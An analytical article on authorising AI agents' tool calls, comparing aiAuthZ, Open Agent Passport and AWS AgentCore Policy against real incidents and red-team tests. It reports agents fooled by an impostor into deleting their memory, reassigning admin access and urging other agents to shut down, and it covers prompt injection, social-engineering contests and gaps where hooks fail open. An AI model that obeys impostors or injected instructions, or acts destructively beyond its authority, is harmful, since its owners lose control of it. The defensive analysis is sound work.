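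This requires one message to each service per change, instead of one lookup per call. If the shop revokes three agents in a day and each uses ten services, the identity service sends thirty messages. A service that misses a message will keep accepting the token, so the shop still needs a fairly short expiry time as a backstop. The identity service and the services it notifies must also support these messages, and someone or something has to notice the problem before the identity service can send them.

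### What would have stopped the Drift theft

Faster revocation would have done little for Drift's customers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and the attacks then stopped, according to Google as reported by CyberScoop. By then the thieves had been exporting data for up to twelve days. They took Cloudflare's data on 17 August, before anyone knew the tokens needed revoking.

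Shorter-lived tokens would not have helped much either. The thief's final session at Cloudflare took 4 minutes and 19 seconds from login to deleting the export job, short enough to fit within the life of a 5-minute token. The thief had been logging in since 12 August, which suggests that the credential was long-lived or that the thief could renew it. A chat agent that works while its customers' staff are asleep needs some lasting credential, and an intruder in Drift's systems could look for that instead.

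Key-bound tokens could have stopped the theft, depending on where Drift kept the key. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. If the secret key had been stored beside those tokens, or in an environment variable, the thieves could have taken it too. DPoP and mutual TLS would then have failed in the same way as bearer tokens.

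Tokens copied to another machine would have been useless if Salesforce had required each request to include a proof signed with a key the thieves couldn't copy. Drift could have kept that key in protected hardware, or in a cloud service that signs on request but never releases the key. The thieves could still have tried to get signatures from inside Drift's AWS environment, though it isn't public whether they had the necessary permissions there. But they would have had to keep working inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft might have noticed them and could have cut them off.

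Attestation might have made that harder by releasing signatures only to approved Drift code. But the thieves were also able to set up automated jobs, called workflows, in Salesloft's GitHub account. If those jobs could have altered the approved software, the altered version would have passed attestation. Request signatures would have added little protection, because nobody was tampering with Drift's requests on the way to Salesforce.

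Accepting tokens only from known internet addresses, a much older control, might have worked as well as any of these. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. The thieves connected from other addresses, some of them belonging to the anonymity network Tor, so Salesforce would have refused those connections if it had restricted Drift's tokens this way. Cloudflare now recommends address restrictions for such integrations, along with binding each session to its original client. Address restrictions have the same weakness as the protected key, since a thief inside Drift's environment could send requests from there.

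To stop a thief who can do that, Salesforce would have needed to limit what Drift itself could do. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, which does not seem to require exporting the text of every support case. A rule against bulk exports by the chat agent would have blocked the 17 August export even if the request had come from Drift's own servers with a genuine proof attached.

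## aiAuthZ: tying each tool call to a verified person

Even with a key that nobody could steal, Salesforce could have verified only that a request came from Drift, not which person, if anyone, had asked for it. aiAuthZ is an experimental gateway that tries to verify who asked. Sai Varun Kodathala built it and published the design and test results in July 2026.

Most of the tests are based on incidents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a group of AI agents. The agents had email accounts, a Discord chat server and permission to run any command on their machines. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. Ash refused at first because the account's permanent user ID had not changed with the name. The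 impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

aiAuthZ would ignore the display name. To give orders as Chris, the impostor would need Chris's secret key.

### From a signed message to a tool call

Chris and the gateway share that key. When Chris sends a message, his software uses the key to compute an HMAC-SHA256 signature, a short code that nobody can feasibly produce without it. The code covers the user, the session, a hash of the text, the time, and a nonce, which is a value that the software uses only once. The gateway then makes three checks:

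1. It recomputes the code with its own copy of the key. If the two codes differ, the sender lacked the key or somebody changed the message on the way.
2. It compares the timestamp with its own clock and rejects a message outside a set window.
3. It looks for the nonce among those it has already accepted, and rejects a repeat.

The timestamp and nonce prevent replay, much as the time and unique identifier do in a DPoP proof. If someone copies Chris's signed order to delete last month's backups and sends it the next day, the gateway rejects it because the timestamp is too old. If they send it within ten seconds, the gateway rejects it because the nonce has already been used. An organisation that runs several gateways must give them a shared list of used nonces. Otherwise, Kodathala warns, one gateway will accept a message that another has already accepted.

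If the message passes, the gateway binds the session to Chris and checks the session's tool calls against his role, whatever names appear in the conversation. Each tool call must cite the latest verified message and arrive within a limited time of it, so the agent can't cite an older message that would suit the call better.

The gateway then applies its policy, checking whether Chris's role may use the tool and whether the arguments, such as a file path or an email recipient, are acceptable. It also counts allowed calls against a limit for each tool. By default, people other than the owner can't use the shell, file or email tools.

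The hash shows that nobody altered Chris's message, but the gateway never compares the tool call with what he wrote. If he asks about tomorrow's weather and the agent then deletes a directory, the call still cites a genuine message from someone who is allowed to delete directories.

### Why the gateway runs on a separate machine

The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit any file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions. If the gateway had run on the same machine, an agent that fell for an impostor might have read Chris's key and signed orders in his name, or rewritten the policy to make the impostor an owner. Kodathala therefore puts the keys and the policy on another host that the agent has no credentials for. Chris also has to keep his own copy of the key off the agent's machine.

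Signing is awkward in practice because Discord's app and ordinary email programs don't compute these signatures, so each person needs extra software. An organisation could run a bridge that recognises people by their Discord IDs and signs for them, but the gateway would then rely on Discord and the bridge to identify people.

The separation also hides the policy from the agent, but only partly. Each refusal includes a reason, such as a forbidden file path, and refused calls don't count towards the rate limit, so an attacker who controls the agent could probably work out much of the policy by trial and error.

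These checks don't help if the agent can act without going through the gateway. Agent frameworks often include their own shell and file tools, and calls to those never reach aiAuthZ. Kodathala supplies a script that looks for such tools in the agent's configuration, and a network configuration that makes the gateway the agent's only route out. The strongest remedy is a credential broker. The agent puts a placeholder in its tool call where a password or key would go, and the gateway fills in the real credential only after authorising the call. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no credential for outside services, though if it has a shell it could still wipe its own files, as Ash did.

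A call can also pass through a checkpoint without being checked. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a different governance system that Shaw had also built. When an argument contained an integer of 2^53 or more, one of Oathpost's enforcement points did not query the policy decision point (PDP), and under the default settings the call went ahead.

Because Chris and the gateway share a key, the gateway could forge Chris's signature. Its log therefore can't prove to an outsider who distrusts the operator that Chris sent a message. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that when agents share a key and pass work to one another, a valid HMAC shows that some holder of the key produced the message, but not that the authority of whoever started the job was passed along unchanged.

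With public-key signatures, only Chris could sign. Kodathala chose HMAC partly for speed, which seems a weak reason because nobody would notice the difference once per message. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured 0.067 milliseconds to verify a common public-key signature and 0.0014 milliseconds for an HMAC. Key management is a better argument for HMAC.

### Fifteen models and eight attacks

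Kodathala first tested whether 15 models would refuse attacks without a gateway, using eight scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. In two of them, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent retrieves. Each model faced each scenario five times, with different amounts of randomness in its output, and failed the scenario if it made the dangerous call at least once.

Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three of the eight. The most expensive model, Opus 4.8, cost about 20 times as much per case as the cheapest and refused half. Qwen3 Max refused one of four, and its provider's rate limits prevented the other tests. Altogether, the models made the dangerous call in 44 of 116 pairings of model and scenario.

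The gateway blocked all 44. This was almost guaranteed, because Kodathala had identified the caller to it as a non-owner, and its policy denied non-owners every tool the attacks required. Kodathala acknowledges this and concludes only that the outcome is the same whichever model is behind the gateway. This is useful because a model's price was a poor guide to whether it would refuse.

The assumption about the caller also excluded the hardest version of the planted-instruction attacks. In real use, the owner may ask the agent to read the poisoned document, and the gateway would then apply the owner's permissions.

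Kodathala also hid an instruction to leak data inside logs of up to about 48,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long and complied at every greater length. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts across five models. The log's length doesn't affect the gateway's check, which depends only on the caller and the call.

### What the person's identity adds

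A comparison of three designs better isolates the value of knowing who is asking. Kodathala reconstructed 11 incidents from *Agents of Chaos* and judged nine to be within the gateway's scope. The two exclusions were an owner's destructive but permitted action and a model provider's censorship.

| Design | In-scope incidents blocked |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with verified identity and rules on arguments | 9 of 9 |
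| Rules on arguments only, in the style of Open Agent Passport | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only, in the style of the Agent Identity Protocol | 0 of 9 |

In the five incidents where the first two designs differ, someone poses as the owner and uses a tool that the owner needs. A policy based only on the action must either allow or forbid the shell command for everyone.

Kodathala wrote all three versions and did not run the original code of the other two systems. The zero is also a little unfair, as Kodathala says, because the Agent Identity Protocol's designers expected people to combine it with a policy engine. The comparison is good evidence that a policy needs the requester's identity, but much weaker evidence that every message needs a signature, because a gateway that received Discord's permanent user ID from a trusted source would also have detected the false Chris.

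The score depends on which person the gateway treats as the caller. In one incident, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher later added malicious rules to the document and reminded Ash to consult it, and Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. aiAuthZ blocks this because the reminder came from a non-owner. If Ash's owner, Chris, had sent the next message, on any subject, and Ash had consulted the same document, its calls would have carried Chris's authority.

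Kodathala ran six models through the nine in-scope reconstructed incidents. Across the 54 pairings, the models made only seven dangerous calls, and in three incidents no model made any. The gateway blocked all seven, but that is too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

The second test set, the AgentDojo benchmark, directly tests injections that use the active user's authority. An agent carries out ordinary tasks while the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Kodathala ran 20 pairings of a banking task with an attack, using Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and set the gateway to allow payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes.

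Verified identity contributed nothing to this result, because the customer and the injected instruction share one identity. Kodathala notes that any gateway with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

Neither model completed an attack even with no defence, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. This is hard to reconcile with the seven calls it blocked. Those calls may not have met the benchmark's criteria for a successful attack, or the models may have retried after a refusal.

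The gateway also refused one legitimate payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. This implies that there were only five ordinary tasks. With attacks present, Gemini 3 Flash completed 40% of its tasks behind the gateway and 60% without it. A bank could refuse fewer legitimate payments by asking the customer to confirm a new payee, but the customer would have to be available.

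### What the reported delay includes

Kodathala reports that a decision adds between 0.006 and 0.030 milliseconds. This figure almost certainly excludes network time, because Kodathala calls the decision a local policy evaluation, and a round trip between two machines usually takes longer than 0.03 milliseconds even inside one data centre. But the design puts the gateway on a separate machine, so every real tool call also requires that round trip.

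The 0.03-millisecond figure supposedly includes two encrypted database writes. This is plausible if the database holds the data in memory and saves it to disk later, but that is probably too little time to save both writes safely to disk.

Other systems show how much it matters which steps a measurement includes. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes holding an agent's outgoing connections until a separate verifier approves them, and *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a local check that saves each decision to disk before allowing the action. Shaw timed whole decisions in Oathpost, including the request to the PDP and the audit record.

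| System | What the time covers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| *Connection Escrow* | Policy evaluation only | 0.024 ms |
| *Connection Escrow* | The whole hold on a connection | 4.3 ms |
| Oathpost (Shaw) | Whole decision, requested from the agent's own process | 39.5 ms |
| CATP (Zhou) | Whole local check, with no remote service | About 85 ms |
| Oathpost (Shaw) | Whole decision, requested through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) gateway | 91.8 ms |

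These systems differ in design and hardware, so we can't predict aiAuthZ's delay from the table. But the table suggests that aiAuthZ's reported figure covers policy evaluation and very little else. Kodathala contrasts it with 53 milliseconds for Open Agent Passport, but *Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives that figure as the processing time of a deployed cloud service.

A realistic delay of 92 milliseconds per tool call might still be acceptable. It would add 3.7 seconds to a task with forty tool calls. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds each, so forty of them would take at least 44 seconds.

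Throughput could be a bigger problem. Like Oathpost, aiAuthZ adds every decision to a chain in which each record contains a hash of the previous one. This makes later edits detectable, but it also means each new record has to wait for the one before it. In *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), one customer's chain on a laptop sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second, and writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision.

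Saving records later would be faster, but a crash could then erase the newest ones. When Shaw configured the database this way and crashed it in five runs, the records of seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared. Every chain still passed verification, because a chain missing its last records looks the same as a complete, shorter chain. Kodathala recommends regularly copying the latest hash to an outside store, but this protects only the records made before the last copy. In a test with 600 records and an outside copy made at record 400, Zhou could detect the deletion of all records after 350 but not the deletion of all records after 550.

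### Agents that work while nobody is there

The time limit after each human message suits an assistant that answers requests as they come in, but fits poorly with an agent that works alone for hours. OpenClaw, the framework that Shapira and colleagues used, starts a turn every 30 minutes by default so that the agent can work through a checklist. It can also run scheduled tasks, such as a briefing at seven each morning. By then, the latest verified message may be one that Chris sent before going to bed. If its time limit has expired, the gateway refuses the agent's tool calls and Chris gets no briefing.

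Kodathala's tests provide little evidence on this, because people started most of the agents' actions in *Agents of Chaos*, and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

The operator could extend the limit to twelve hours, but then any poisoned email the agent reads overnight could trigger actions under Chris's authority. A permission can also go stale overnight, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that this can happen without any change to the agent. Asking Chris to sign again every hour would defeat the purpose of leaving the agent to work. A scheduler could hold Chris's key and sign for him, but the signature would then show only that the scheduled time had arrived.

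It might be better for Chris to sign a narrow standing instruction in advance that lets the agent read his calendar and email a summary to his own address each morning until the end of the month. The gateway would check each morning's calls against that instruction and require a new message for anything else. An injected instruction could still distort the summary, but it could not use the rest of Chris's permissions. The gateway would need rules for tasks as well as roles, and someone would have to foresee what each task requires.

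## Open Agent Passport: a central service that decides each tool call

Open Agent Passport (OAP) attaches permissions to the agent instead of to the person who last gave it an order, so the agent can do scheduled work, such as preparing a 7 a.m. briefing, without a new message from its owner. Before each tool call, the software running the agent sends the proposed call to a central policy decision point (PDP) and waits for its decision. Uchi Uchibeke described the design in *Before the Tool Call* in March 2026. Uchibeke also founded APort Technologies, which develops and runs the service.

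As Kodathala points out in *aiAuthZ* (2026), OAP authenticates the agent's passport but not the person who sends each message, so the PDP can't tell whether a message came from Chris or an impostor.

### The passport, the policy pack and the hook

A passport is a signed document listing what one agent may do. The example in *Before the Tool Call* belongs to a research agent at a fictional company. It gives the agent's identifier and status and lists its capabilities (fetching web pages, reading files and making payments). It also sets limits, including $5,000 per payment, $25,000 a day and 60 calls a minute. A registry signs the passport, so changing the $5,000 limit, for example, would invalidate the signature.

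The passport also has an assurance level, which reflects how thoroughly somebody verified the identity behind it. Level L2 requires a verified GitHub account, and one of the highest levels requires a government-issued ID.

A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action. The pack for refunds requires every request to include an amount, a currency and a reason code, and it accepts only passports at L2 or above. Its three rules block a refund if the amount exceeds the passport's limit, the passport doesn't support the currency, or the reason code isn't on the passport's list. Each agent's limits are in its passport, so a company can use one pack for many agents with different limits. The library had 21 packs in March, for actions such as payments, file access, shell commands and merging code.

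The hook is the policy enforcement point (PEP), a piece of code in the agent framework, which is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The framework runs the hook before every call and waits for the decision. The hook sends the PDP a structured request with fields such as the recipient and the amount. The PDP never receives the conversation, so an attacker's arguments can persuade the model to request a payment but cannot sway the PDP's check of that request.

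aiAuthZ puts its enforcement point on a separate machine, while OAP's hook runs inside the agent's own framework. With the hosted service, the passport and the rules are still elsewhere, so an agent that can edit its own files can't raise its own limits.

### Two payments through the algorithm

For each proposed call, the PDP goes through these steps in order:

1. If the passport's status is anything other than active, refuse.
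2. If the passport doesn't list the capability that the call needs, refuse.
3. Look up the policy pack for that capability. If there is none, refuse.
4. If the passport's assurance level is below the pack's minimum, refuse.
5. Evaluate the pack's rules one at a time, and refuse as soon as one of them applies.
6. If the passport requires approval, refer the call to a person.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

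The PDP returns a signed record of every decision. Uchibeke says the service also verifies the passport's signature on every call, but the published algorithm omits that step.

Suppose an agent has an active L2 passport that lets it make payments in US dollars of up to $100. The model proposes to pay a supplier $60. The status, capability and assurance level are all in order, and the PDP finds the payment pack. The amount is under the limit, no other rule applies, and the passport doesn't require approval. The PDP returns "allow", and the framework makes the payment.

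Now the model proposes to pay $500. The first four steps are the same as before, but at step 5 the amount exceeds the limit. The PDP returns "deny" with the code `oap.limit_exceeded`, and the payment system never receives the call. Uchibeke uses a similar $500 payment as an example of what a sandbox would miss, because a sandbox restricts which files and servers the agent can reach, and the agent is supposed to reach the payment server.

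The sample refusal also gives a reason in plain words, that $500 exceeds the limit of $100. This helps the agent explain the problem to an honest user, but it also reveals the limit to an attacker, who can then ask for $100.

The algorithm can't express the online shop's rule for refunds, which sends amounts between $200 and $1,000 to a supervisor. A rule in a pack can only refuse a call, and the approval setting in step 6 doesn't depend on the amount. The shop would have to refuse the $500 refund or send every $20 refund to a supervisor too. In March 2026 the reference implementation did not yet support step 6, so a company that wanted human approval had to build it separately.

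### Five claimed properties

Uchibeke claims five properties for the design:

- Determinism: the same call, passport and pack always produce the same decision.
- Completeness: every valid request receives a decision.
- Failing closed: an invalid passport or a missing pack leads to a refusal.
- Non-bypassability: a call can't run unless the decision is "allow".
- Auditability: every decision produces a signed record.

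Decisions on the $100 limit are deterministic because the PDP only compares two numbers and doesn't consult a model. Determinism is harder to establish for the sample passport's $25,000 daily limit, because the decision depends on what the agent has already spent that day, and neither the passport nor the pack contains that total. The proof assumes that rules use no such outside information. Uchibeke acknowledges that this version evaluates each call in isolation, and says that a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

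The claim that nobody can bypass the check depends on the agent framework, because only the framework can stop a call when the PDP returns "deny". Uchibeke says so directly, and presents the five properties as conditional on the framework invoking the hook correctly. APort's *Security Model & Trust Boundaries* says customers have to trust that hooks run as designed, that tools can't get around them, and that the framework reports each call accurately. A compromised framework could report a $60 payment, get the PDP's approval, and then make a $500 payment that the PDP never checked.

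OpenClaw, one of the frameworks that OAP supports, has already had a flaw of this sort. In versions before 2026.5.6, some commands could skip the hook, according to *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. INCIBE rates the flaw as low in severity, but a company relying on OAP would have had no decision or record for those commands.

Failing closed also depends partly on the framework. If the PDP is unreachable, OAP's hook blocks the call by default, although APort offers a setting that lets it through. But if the hook itself crashes in Cursor, a coding tool that OAP supports, the action goes ahead unless someone has set the `failClosed` option, according to Cursor's *Hooks* documentation. Anthropic documents a similar default in its coding agent, Claude Code. If a hook calls a tool on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server and the tool returns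 an error, execution continues.

The payment system could reduce this dependence by requiring the signed decision and verifying it before paying. The decision would have to specify the amount and the recipient, so that nobody could use the approval for one payment to make another.

### The contest

APort tested the design in public from 6 to 11 March 2026. Participants chatted with AI agents playing bank staff and tried to talk them into transferring simulated money. The test had five levels, each with a different passport, and $6,500 in prizes, including $5,000 for Level 5. *Before the Tool Call* reports 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions.

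The paper mainly compares the two extremes, Level 1 and Level 5. At Level 1, where the policy let the agent pay almost anyone, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At Level 5, under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

Uchibeke, in *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker*, gives results for all five levels, from a count made very slightly earlier:

| Level | What the policy allowed | Attempts | Success rate | Decisions that were refusals |
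|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 788 | 74.6% | 1% |
| 2 | Three recipients, up to $2,500 | 916 | 15.4% | 66% |
| 3 | One recipient, up to $500 | 572 | 18.0% | 19% |
| 4 | One recipient, with an audit code | 1,371 | 87.2% | 15% |
| 5 | No payments | 877 | 0% | 100% |

*Before the Tool Call* describes the Level 5 policy inconsistently. In one place the policy has zero capabilities and a $0 limit, but in another it permits transfers to allowed recipients within the currency limits. Both descriptions could be literally true if the list of recipients was empty, but the second suggests that some payments were possible.

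Uchibeke's *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions* calls Level 5 "unwinnable by design" and prints a passport with no capabilities, no recipients and a limit of zero. The published reasons for refusal are consistent with this. The 1,453 refusals for an unknown capability, 308 for a missing capability and 150 for malformed requests at Level 5 add up to 1,911, exactly the number of decisions at that level. So the PDP seems to have refused every well-formed request at step 2, without ever having to compare an amount or a recipient.

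The score of zero therefore doesn't show whether the policy would allow useful work. A policy for a real payment agent has to stop the wrong payments and let the right ones through, but Level 5 had no right payments, so disconnecting the payment system would have produced the same score. An agent under this policy could never pay a supplier or refund a customer.

Hundreds of attempts without a bypass do make an easily found bug in the software less likely. On the event's public CTFtime listing, *APort Vault CTF* (2026), one participant described trying alternative request formats and tampering with the web page's state, and getting the same refusal every time. Uchibeke replied that winning was meant to require bypassing the guardrail. However, the participants reached the bank through a chat page, so they had little chance to attack the framework that runs the hook.

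Participants also chose which level to attempt. Uchibeke acknowledges this and says that Level 5 drew more persistent attackers, but still calls the two populations comparable. The difference hardly matters for Level 5, which nobody could have won, but it matters more for the levels in between. Another participant complained on CTFtime that, days after the start, the organisers had added the transaction history, which contained addresses needed for Levels 2 to 4. Uchibeke answered that the only change was to add hints, but on either account some players had more help than others.

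Level 4 is more informative about central decisions than Level 5. According to Uchibeke, players found the approved recipient by trying one address after another in the bank's verification tool. They then persuaded the model to reveal the format of an audit code and submitted transfers that the PDP correctly allowed because they satisfied every rule.

The rule checked the code's format but apparently not whether an auditor had issued it. This is the same mistake as letting the model fill in a field that reads "customer verified: yes". A bank could fix it by having the PDP look up each code in the auditors' records. The limit on recipients still helped, because the only address that could receive the money belonged to the bank.

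### Replaying the attacks

Uchibeke later ran a much better test on the levels where some payments were allowed. In *APort Vault* (2026), Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attack attempts from the contest against 14 models. In one condition, the bank carried out every transfer that the model requested. In the other, a local copy of the OAP engine checked each transfer first. The results for Levels 2 to 4 were:

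| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some models lacked complete results with the check in place. Uchibeke ran 68,970 combinations of model and attack both with and without the check. In those, there were 105 forbidden payments without it and none with it.

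This zero is more informative because the engine had to decide which payments to allow. It let more than 25,000 runs end in a payment and refused 187 individual transfer calls, 148 of them because of the recipient. But every prompt came from someone attacking the bank, so the test can't show how often the policy would obstruct legitimate work.

The benefit is also far smaller than you might expect from the contest's 74.6%. Without any check, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 0.18% of runs, and five of the 14 models never did. The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 sessions in which people had written these attacks, and 67 of the failures came from one session. But the attacks were recorded and couldn't be adapted to the model's replies, so a live attacker might do better against one of these models.

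In 103 of the original attempts, the attacker had typed a fake result from the bank's verification tool showing that the recipient had already passed. When Uchibeke replayed these conversations in full, seven models made 111 of the 140 forbidden payments. With the check in place, these conversations produced none, because the engine looked up the recipient in the passport and ignored the fake result.

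Uchibeke founded the company whose product was tested, and also designed, ran and analysed the test. Uchibeke discloses this conflict of interest. Outsiders can recompute most of the counts from the released data and analysis script, which makes the conflict easier to accept. Nobody can recompute the contest's comparison between Levels 1 and 5, but the Level 5 result follows from the policy anyway.

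### What one decision costs

*Before the Tool Call* gives timings for the cloud service in four configurations, with 1,000 requests in each, and for evaluation on the agent's own machine:

| | p50 | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 53–54 ms | 62–63 ms | 71–77 ms |
| Local evaluation | 174 ms | 243 ms | 358 ms |

The cloud figures cover processing on the server and exclude the client's network trip. They still include much more than aiAuthZ's 0.03 milliseconds. Uchibeke breaks the 53 milliseconds down approximately:

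| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Looking up the passport | 20 ms |
| Evaluating the policy | 15 ms |
| Signing the decision | 10 ms |
| Handling the web request | 8 ms |

Fifteen milliseconds is a long time for the handful of comparisons in a typical pack, so that step presumably includes other work, such as loading the pack. Writing the central audit log takes about another 9 milliseconds, but the service does this after returning the decision. The agent therefore doesn't wait for the log, but a crash before the service writes it could leave a payment without a central record.

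Caching the passport would shorten the lookup, but the cached copy can be out of date when someone suspends the agent. APort's figures for how quickly a suspension takes effect range from 30 seconds in the paper to under 15 seconds in its installation guide and under 200 milliseconds in its security documentation. An agent that makes one call a second could make about 30 more calls before the slowest suspension took effect, and perhaps one before the fastest.

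Local evaluation took 174 milliseconds, three times as long as the remote service, because it started a new Python process for every decision. A local evaluator that stayed running would avoid most of that delay, so this result doesn't show that local evaluation is slow in general.

### From one call to two hundred

An agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. For 200 calls in sequence, the service's processing adds

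200 × 53 ms = 10.6 seconds.

If each request also spends 30 milliseconds on the network, the total is

200 × (53 + 30) ms = 16.6 seconds.

The 30-millisecond figure is an assumption, but it is consistent with APort's estimate of about 60 to 100 milliseconds for a call to the service. With the slow local version, the same task would wait 34.8 seconds.

These totals treat the median as the average, which is reasonable here because even the p99 is less than 25 milliseconds above the median. The totals would be too low if a few requests took much longer. For example, if one request in a thousand hung for ten seconds, the average would rise by 10 milliseconds and the expected time for 200 calls by 2 seconds.

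Whether 16.6 seconds matters depends on the tools. Uchibeke puts a typical tool call at between 200 milliseconds and several seconds:

| Time per tool call | 200 tool calls | Added by 16.6 s of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 40 s | 42% |
| 2 s | 400 s | 4% |

The model also takes time to choose each call. At 1.1 seconds per call, the fastest speed in Kodathala's tests, 200 calls take 220 seconds to choose. Including that time, the checks make the whole task only about 6% longer, even with the quickest tools. In Uchibeke's replay, complete runs had median times of 8.2 to 66.8 seconds, depending on the model and the length of the attack, and the check made no measurable difference. That replay used the local engine without the cloud service, so it did not measure network delay.

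Some agents make many calls at once, for example to fetch a hundred documents. The checks then overlap, so their delays don't add up. But if the agent needs all hundred results before it can continue, it has to wait for the slowest.

By definition, each check has a 99% chance of staying at or below the p99. If the delays are independent, the chance that all hundred do so is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one exceeds the p99 is therefore

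1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A delay that affects one call in a hundred therefore affects most batches of a hundred calls. This matters little for this service as long as its slowest requests aren't much slower than the p99. A typical batch would wait a little over 75 milliseconds plus the network trip, compared with 8.3 seconds for a hundred checks run one after another.

Real delays are often not independent. If the service slows down briefly, all hundred requests may be slow together. Fewer batches would then contain a slow check, but nearly every call in those batches would be late.

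The benchmark gives little information about the slowest requests. With 1,000 requests in each configuration, only about ten lie above the p99, and Uchibeke doesn't report how long they took. The paper also includes no tests at 10,000 or more decisions a second, a rate Uchibeke describes as typical of large companies.

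## Amazon's AgentCore Policy: writing and maintaining the rules

Open Agent Passport (OAP) comes with a library of ready-made policy packs, while Amazon's service leaves most of the rules to the customer and so better shows the work of writing and maintaining them. The service, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, is part of AgentCore, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for running AI agents. AWS released a preview in December 2025 and announced the full service the following March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

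### One call through the gateway

The policy enforcement point (PEP) is AgentCore Gateway, and the policy decision point (PDP) is a policy engine attached to it. If the online shop used the service, its support agent's $500 refund would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway, along with an OAuth token.
2. The gateway verifies the token. The token's claims, such as the caller's role, become tags on the principal, which is the party making the request. The call's arguments, such as the order number and the amount, become the request's input.
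3. The policy engine evaluates the request against the shop's policies.
4. If the answer is allow, the gateway forwards the call to the payment system. Otherwise it returns an error.
5. The service records the decision in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring system.

When the agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policies would always block. If an injected memo prompts the agent to call one of these hidden tools, the policy engine still refuses the call.

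### The refund rule in Cedar

Customers write their policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. Here are two of the shop's limits, with the gateway's identifier shortened:

```
// Support may refund up to $200.
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
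  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};

// Nobody may refund more than $1,000.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 1000 };
```

Each policy permits or forbids an action. The part in round brackets specifies who the policy applies to, what action it covers and where, and the `when` clause adds conditions. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine refuses a request if any forbid policy matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit policy matches and refuses it if none does. The order of the policies makes no difference.

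A $150 refund matches the permit and goes through. A $500 refund matches neither policy, so the engine refuses it by default. A $1,500 refund matches the forbid, which is redundant for now because no permit covers that amount. But if someone later adds a permit for managers with no upper limit, the forbid will still block anything over $1,000.

The shop wanted a supervisor to decide on the $500 refund, but Cedar can't express that because it only returns allow or deny. AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions about earlier calls in the same session. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a bank example in which the agent calls a tool that asks a supervisor to approve a charge. The policy blocks any refund over $500 unless an approval for that charge was recorded in the last 30 minutes. The shop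 could do the same by raising its permit to $1,000 and forbidding refunds over $200 that lack a recorded approval.

The bank's approval tool receives the charge but not the amount. A supervisor who means to approve a $600 refund therefore also allows a $2,000 refund on the same charge, or several refunds in a row, for half an hour. To block the larger refund, the bank could add the amount to the approval request and make the policy compare the approved amount with the refund amount.

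### What automated analysis can prove

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so every evaluation finishes. These restrictions also let software translate policies into logical formulas and reason about every possible request, instead of testing a sample. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows four kinds of result:

| What the analysis finds | Example |
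|---|---|
| A policy that can never apply | The customer's tier must be both gold and platinum |
| A policy that always applies | The order is for at least 100 items, or for fewer than 100 |
| Policies that conflict | One permits gold customers' refunds under $100, and another forbids their refunds under $500 |
| A change that allows more | An exception for limited-edition products now covers only orders over 200 items |

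The last change lets a customer who orders 73 limited-edition items get a discount that the old policy refused, even though the added condition makes the new policy look stricter.

These proofs don't establish that a policy does what its author meant. In April 2026, for example, AWS's own documentation stated a rule allowing refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar policy beneath it required an amount under 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This policy gives general checks nothing to flag, because it allows some requests, refuses others and contains no contradiction.

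The shop could catch such a mistake by having a second person write a simple policy with the intended limit. Cedar's open-source analysis tool could then prove whether the two policies allow the same refunds. The comparison helps only if the second person reads the rule correctly.

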